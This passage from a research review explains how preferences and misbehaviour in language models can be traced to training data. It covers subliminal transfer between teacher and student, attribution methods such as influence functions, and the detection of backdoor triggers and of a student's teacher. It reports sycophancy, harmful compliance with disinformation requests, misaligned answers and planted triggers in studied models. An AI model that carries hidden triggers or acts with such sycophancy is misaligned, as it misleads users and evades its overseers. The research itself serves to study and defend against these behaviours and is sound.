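The effects were very small. A typical one changed the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by a factor of 1.07, which would turn an even split into about 52 to 48. The animals that students named rarely changed. With a judge from the other model family, none of the 46 versions showed transfer, because that judge's favourite lists weren't the ones that shift this student's preferences.

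When the judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students had moved towards its preference by the end of training in four of twelve versions and away from it in two. The reward in all these experiments was the probability the judge assigned to the text. Commercial judges usually write a grade, which is much coarser and may carry less of this kind of signal.

### What this could explain in real siblings

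Subliminal learning can make two models with the same base differ only if one of them learned from a teacher that shares that base and has preferences the other's teachers lack. Olmo 3 hardly meets this condition, because most of its training responses came from Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models, none of which shares weights with it. The same is true of the Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1, and of Google DeepMind's Gemini teacher and student. Subliminal learning therefore probably explains almost none of the differences in these models' preferences.

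DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a better candidate for this kind of transfer, because R1 was trained on solutions written by an earlier checkpoint from their shared base. Any preference that the checkpoint acquired during reinforcement learning could have passed to R1 through 600,000 correct solutions in mathematics and code, and filtering their content would not have stopped it. The same transfer could happen whenever a company trains a new model on the outputs of a predecessor with the same base.

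How large the effect would be is unknown. An owl-loving teacher instructed to think about owls all the time as it writes every training example is an extreme case, and a model that mildly prefers one airline would leave a much weaker signal. Dubiński and colleagues note that production datasets are also larger and more varied, and may overlap with the trait in meaning, which could make transfer stronger. More of the transfer would then also happen in ordinary ways, through mild examples and style, which don't require shared weights.

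Developers could estimate how much of a trait transfers subliminally by training two students on the same filtered answers, one built on the teacher's base model and one on a model from another family. If both can learn the trait from direct training, whatever the first student learns beyond the second is a rough estimate of the subliminal part. In the letter-counting experiment, this difference was the entire effect. Nobody seems to have run the comparison for brands, politics or attitudes to risk. Such a comparison should test the students under both their training system prompt and the default one, since the wolf results suggest that a preference can be strong under one and undetectable under the other.

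## Tracing a difference in preferences to training data

Most of the experiments described so far change the training data and then measure the effect on the model. Someone who notices that two finished models recommend different laptops has to work backwards from that difference to the training stage, the dataset within that stage, or even the individual examples that caused it. Comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage shows when the preference appeared, and retraining on altered data shows whether a particular dataset matters. Researchers usually have to estimate the effect of a single example, because testing each of the 2.27 million examples in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data separately would take 2.27 million training runs.

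### Checkpoints and altered datasets

Asking every checkpoint the same forced-choice questions will usually reveal the stage at which a preference appeared. Behaviours that occur once in thousands of responses are harder to catch. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make them more common. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, compares the scores (logits) that two checkpoints give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

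$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}).$$

With $\alpha = 20$, a stage that raises the probability of one brand from 50 to 52 per cent in a one-token choice between two brands would appear to raise it to 84 per cent.

In a test with one harmful request, OLMo 2 1B refused in all 50,000 attempts before RLVR and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. Five per cent of the way through RLVR, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but amplified sampling produced a harmful answer once in 25 attempts. Amplified sampling can therefore show early which way a training stage is changing a model's behaviour, although it greatly overstates how often the behaviour occurs.

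Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tries to trace a change in OLMo 2 7B's behavior to the training data responsible. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied with such requests, but only if they also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

The researchers collected 150 requests of this kind. For each, they subtracted the model's average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then averaged these differences to get a vector for the behaviour. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 preference pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the behaviour vector. They then altered the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and tested the new model on 120 prompts from real users.

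Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78 per cent but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty models had written the responses, and deleting the data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. This last result may be partly due to deleting more data, since four models would account for about 75,000 pairs if all 20 contributed equally.

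Goodfire also ranked the pairs with a judge model, which compared the toxicity of the two responses, and with a gradient-based method. Both did better than the activation method when the fewest pairs were deleted but worse when the most were deleted. The judge cost about $500 and the gradient-based method about $320, compared with $30 for the activation method once the vector was ready.

This case is unusually easy to trace because the behaviour appears directly in the preference data. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refuses. By contrast, removing 60,000 pairs did little to reduce Olmo 3's sycophancy, which hardly any of the pairs display. A preference for one brand of running shoe is probably more like the sycophancy case, since Parikh's search of the preference data found almost no relevant recommendations.

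### How influence functions work

The most direct measure of one example's effect is leave-one-out, which means retraining without the example and seeing how the behaviour changes. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, apply the standard formula to SFT. The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose a number $f(\theta)$ that measures the behaviour and changes smoothly with the weights $\theta$. For two laptops, it could be the log-odds of recommending one over the other.
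2. Give one training example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. If $L(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $N$ examples and $L_i(\theta)$ the loss on this one, training now minimises
$$L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L_i(\theta).$$
3. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L_i(\theta) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The weights therefore move by $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta)$.
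4. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the behaviour to get the influence of the example:
$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta).$$

The last factor is, up to sign, the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian enlarges that push in directions where the training loss has low curvature and shrinks it where the curvature is high. The first factor measures how much the resulting change in the weights affects the behaviour. Deleting an example corresponds to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the behaviour is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)/N$.

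Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the log-odds of recommending brand $A$, and trains on 100 recommendations, 70 of them for $A$. Training ends at $w = \ln(70/30) = 0.847$. The Hessian is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and the loss gradient of an example that recommends $A$ is $-0.3$, so each such example has an influence on $w$ of $0.3/0.21 = 1.43$. The formula predicts that deleting one will lower $w$ by 0.0143, close to the 0.0144 from retraining. It is much less accurate for deleting 40 of them, where the predictions add up to 0.57 but retraining would lower $w$ by 0.85.

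The formula assumes that training has converged and that the loss curves upwards around the final weights. Neither is true of deep networks such as language models, as Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE*. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the examples. The full Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Even so, scoring 25,000 examples for the LoRA model in the filtering experiments took Rosser and Lee about two hours on eight H200 processors.

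Some methods save time by leaving out the Hessian and comparing the two gradients directly. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead measures an example's effect on a direction in the activations that represents a concept, such as malice. It shows mathematically that simple probe methods, which score examples by their activations along such a direction, roughly approximate this effect. On a real dataset for training assistants, the probe methods were about 20 times as fast and nearly as good at filtering out harmful examples.

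A simple method can be more accurate than an elaborate one. In Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, deleting the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7 to 12.2 per cent, hardly better than deleting a random half. Deleting the examples chosen by a simple probe lowered it to 2.7 per cent. A method based on activation shifts found fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC did (4,058 against 4,249), yet deleting its choices lowered the rate to 6.1 per cent. Either some bad examples matter much more than others or these rates are quite noisy.

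### Why each example can score zero

Even a perfect leave-one-out test can miss the cause of a preference. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar examples in which the assistant recommends the same laptop, and any 10 of them are enough to teach the preference. Removing any one leaves 99, so the preference doesn't change and each example scores zero. The 100 scores therefore add up to zero, even though the examples together cause the whole preference.

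An influence function would also give zero, because slightly changing the weight of one example makes no difference. Deleting examples has an effect only when fewer than 10 remain. Even a filter that found 85 of the 100 would leave 15, so the retrained model would recommend the laptop as often as before.

Dagli and colleagues identify the assumption that fails here. Most attribution methods treat the effect of removing a set of examples $A$ as the sum of separate effects:

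$$\delta(A) \approx \sum_{z_i \in A} w_i.$$

For the laptop, the left side is the entire preference when $A$ contains all 100 examples, and the right side is zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit differently. Computing them means adding the examples in a random order, recording how much each one changes the result, and averaging over many orders. The tenth laptop example added always creates the preference, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be tenth, so each gets one hundredth of the credit. This is fairer but takes a lot of computation, because it requires training on many different subsets.

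Those subsets also need to be sized so that the preference appears in some runs but not others. A random half of the data would contain about 50 laptop examples, so the preference would appear in practically every run and researchers would learn nothing from the experiment. With a random tenth, it would appear in about 55 per cent of runs, and researchers could see which examples were responsible for it.

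STRIDE avoids the retraining by learning small changes to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on each subset, then uses the results to compute a score for every example. Dagli and colleagues report that on pretraining data, these scores predict the effects of removing data better than earlier methods do, and that STRIDE runs over 12 times as fast as the strongest of those methods. But it still assumes that effects add up and that only a small fraction of examples matter for any one prediction. The second assumption is more plausible for a fact than for a preference that examples throughout the dataset each support weakly.

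Real training has no sharp threshold at 10 examples, but redundancy is one plausible reason why filtering so often fails. Another is that the base model may already have had most of the behaviours before SFT. Rosser and Lee cut off responses from Olmo 3 Think's SFT checkpoint just before a behaviour appeared and had the base model continue them. For most behaviours, the base model did much the same as the trained one. Telling users that their feelings are valid was an exception. The model does seem to have learned that behaviour during SFT, yet filtering still failed to remove it, so redundancy is a better explanation in that case.

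### Tests of attribution methods

Two methods for estimating the influence of training examples can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence score depends on three choices: how to measure the behaviour, what change to make to the example, and how training would respond to that change. They tested this with a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. When they ranked examples by their effect after one further training step, the ranking had almost nothing in common with the one based on retraining to a new minimum.

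How the behaviour is measured matters a great deal in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some questions wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Methods that measured the probability of the answer scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

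In another test, a trigger phrase made the model answer wrongly in certain contexts. The best method for ranking training examples scored 0.87 when it measured the probability of the answer and 0.48 when it used the more common measure, loss on the whole response. A random ranking scored 0.11. Deleting the top tenth of the examples in the better ranking and retraining the model reduced the trigger's success from 81 to about 5 per cent, with little effect on normal accuracy. Measuring the probability of naming a brand should therefore trace a brand preference better than measuring the loss on a whole paragraph of advice. No single token would be enough to measure a preference that shows in tone or framing.

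Luo and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify examples that are useful for changing a model's abstention, meaning its tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models with one to seven billion parameters, they selected the 2.5 per cent of SFT examples with the highest influence on abstention and the 2.5 per cent with the lowest. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, then retrained the model with the data in the same order. They also made the same changes to random examples.

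Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting them moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and moved it more than rewriting random examples did. Refusals of unsafe requests showed the same contrast.

The formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, so it should predict what happens when examples are deleted or doubled. The success of rewriting shows that the ranking finds prompts where a new response will affect the behaviour, but not that the old responses caused it. Redundancy could explain the difference between deletion and rewriting, because many similar examples still train the model towards the same behaviour after a deletion, whereas rewritten responses contradict those examples, as in Google DeepMind's response-swapping experiments.

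An example's main effect may also be one its writer didn't intend. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how each of 200 SFT examples would change a simple model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. Many examples affected several features at once, and for some the largest effect was on an unintended one. Retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. However, the simple model predicted refusals of harmful prompts only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (67.3 against 62.6 per cent).

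Reinforcement learning is harder to trace than SFT because the model generates its own training text. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. He briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, he gave a bonus to some of the rollouts that contained QZXBT. In a similar earlier setup, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 points, while removing random ones had no effect, so a good attribution method should identify the rewarded rollouts.

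Nautiyal's test suite, BehaviorTrace, compares attribution methods with controls that use no information about the behaviour. One control ranks training steps by the size of their gradient. Its precision was 39 to 42 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for chance, and it matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. This is probably because GRPO learns only from groups in which some rollouts receive higher rewards than others, and the bonus created such differences. The attribution methods had found the steps at which the model learned anything, but among those steps no method did clearly better than chance.

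Results for individual rollouts were unstable. After Nautiyal controlled for how fluent each rollout was, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs that differed only in random seed, where 0.5 is chance. The second run's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a fresh sample of rollouts from the same model. The gradient of the planted word alone pointed in the right direction in all three runs, so tracing particular words may work better than tracing whole responses.

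These tests used one small model and one very odd word, so they don't rule out attribution in reinforcement learning generally. The problem with gradient size may also depend on the version of GRPO, because Nautiyal's version divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group and Olmo 3's does not. But one high-scoring run is not enough evidence for any method.

Attribution to pretraining data is weaker still. Vetter and colleagues studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose developers keep the pretraining data secret, so the researchers searched documents from Olmo 3's data instead. To test whether the documents that matched persona features could cause misalignment, they turned 1,000 of them into prompts and responses and fine-tuned three of the models on these. At most 4.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32 per cent were incoherent.

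Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote new examples on the subjects of the matching documents, and 4.0 per cent when the subjects came from random documents. The content of the matching documents therefore seems to matter. But Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. Documents about villains can activate a villain feature without having helped to create it. Researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with such documents added or removed to find out whether they did.

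### What a finished model reveals about its training

Researchers without access to the training data can still look for traces of it in the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave each pair 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They identified the words each average made more likely, and added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

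One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its activation differences pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although a human reader could not have found cats in the training data. The researchers also gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could ask each pair of models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results identified it for 39 per cent.

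The method worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with its base model instead of the chat model it came from. This would help outsiders, because developers who publish a base model and a finished one often publish nothing in between.

However, the traces come from narrow training. When every example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by always weakly representing cakes, even when it processes unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary web text removes this advantage. When the training data contained equal amounts of web text and narrow examples, none of the agents could reliably identify the subject of the narrow examples. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

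A developer's usual post-training covers thousands of subjects, so finding no trace of a brand or a political position in the activations would be very weak evidence that the data hadn't favoured it. The result also calls for caution about the many experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning that use narrow fine-tuning, because their effects may be stronger and easier to find than those in an ordinary assistant.

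### Identifying a student's teacher

A student's preferences may come from its teacher, but developers don't always name the teacher. Asking whether a student finds a teacher's text probable is a poor test, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, such as an earlier version of the student. For text $y_k$ by candidate teacher $k$, the score is

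$$s_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k),$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference and the student. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose that the earlier version of the student has a loss of 0.55 on teacher $A$'s text and 0.90 on teacher $B$'s, and that the student now has losses of 0.50 and 0.60. It has improved by 0.05 on $A$'s text and by 0.30 on $B$'s, which suggests that $B$ was its teacher, even though its loss is still lower on $A$'s text.

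The researchers trained 24 students on the output of known teachers, kept the 19 that improved on their base models and tested four candidate teachers for each. Their method identified the right teacher every time. Without the reference, the student's loss alone identified Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher in 29 per cent of cases and never identified the other two teachers.

This accuracy applies to a student that had one teacher and finished its training with SFT. Olmo 3 Think had several teachers and then went through DPO and RLVR, so the method might do much worse on it. The candidate teachers may also have learned from each other. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 was the best match. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, then Think learned from R1 partly through QwQ-32B and partly directly, and the two teachers' influence would be hard to separate.

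In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) describe a test for whether a suspect model was trained on a teacher model's reasoning traces. The teacher's owner can run it with a log of the suspect's requests. They fine-tuned 50 Llama-3.2-3B models on a Qwen teacher's traces and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each model predicted the traces. A single trace barely separated the two groups (0.67, where 0.5 is chance), but combining 500 traces separated them perfectly. The test still worked when the suspect had trained on paraphrased traces.

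Its weakness is that the 50 independent models used for comparison had seen no reasoning traces at all, so a model that had learned from another teacher's traces might also appear to have learned from the suspected one. For preferences, the teacher's identity is what matters. The name a model gives itself is much weaker evidence of that identity, since the Olmo 3 base model in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* often called itself GPT even after fine-tuning on text by human writers.

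### When the training data are secret

Most commercial developers publish neither their training data nor their intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can then measure a difference between two models, but they can rarely explain it. They may not even know whether the models share a base. Each further release would let them answer more:

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
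| Access to the finished models | Whether their choices differ |
| The weights of the finished models and their base | Whether the base already had the preference, whether there are signs of narrow fine-tuning, and sometimes a likely teacher |
| A checkpoint after every stage | At which stage the preference appeared |
| The training data | Whether the data express the preference, and which examples are worth testing |
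| The data, code and settings | Whether changing the data changes the preference, if the outsiders can afford to retrain |

A useful data release needs to include more than the responses the developer wanted the model to imitate. For DPO, researchers also need the rejected responses. For reinforcement learning, they need the rollouts, their rewards and the judge that scored them. Nautiyal's logs kept only a code for each rollout, not its text, so he had to generate new rollouts for part of the analysis. Researchers also benefit from knowing which model wrote each response, since Goodfire could not have removed the four worst sources without that information.

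Developers can run these tests on their own models. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found that particular datasets had caused Claude to make up information drawn from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward in much the same way. Outsiders have to take such findings largely on trust. A company that can't publish its data could still let independent researchers choose which data to remove or rewrite, do the retraining itself and publish the results.

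These tests take a lot of computing power, even with full access to the training data. Rosser and Lee had all of Olmo 3's SFT data but only enough computing power to train on about 1 per cent of it. Each version would also need several runs with different seeds, because the seed alone can change the result. In Nautiyal's three runs, which were identical apart from the seed, the finished model gave the planted answer to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts.
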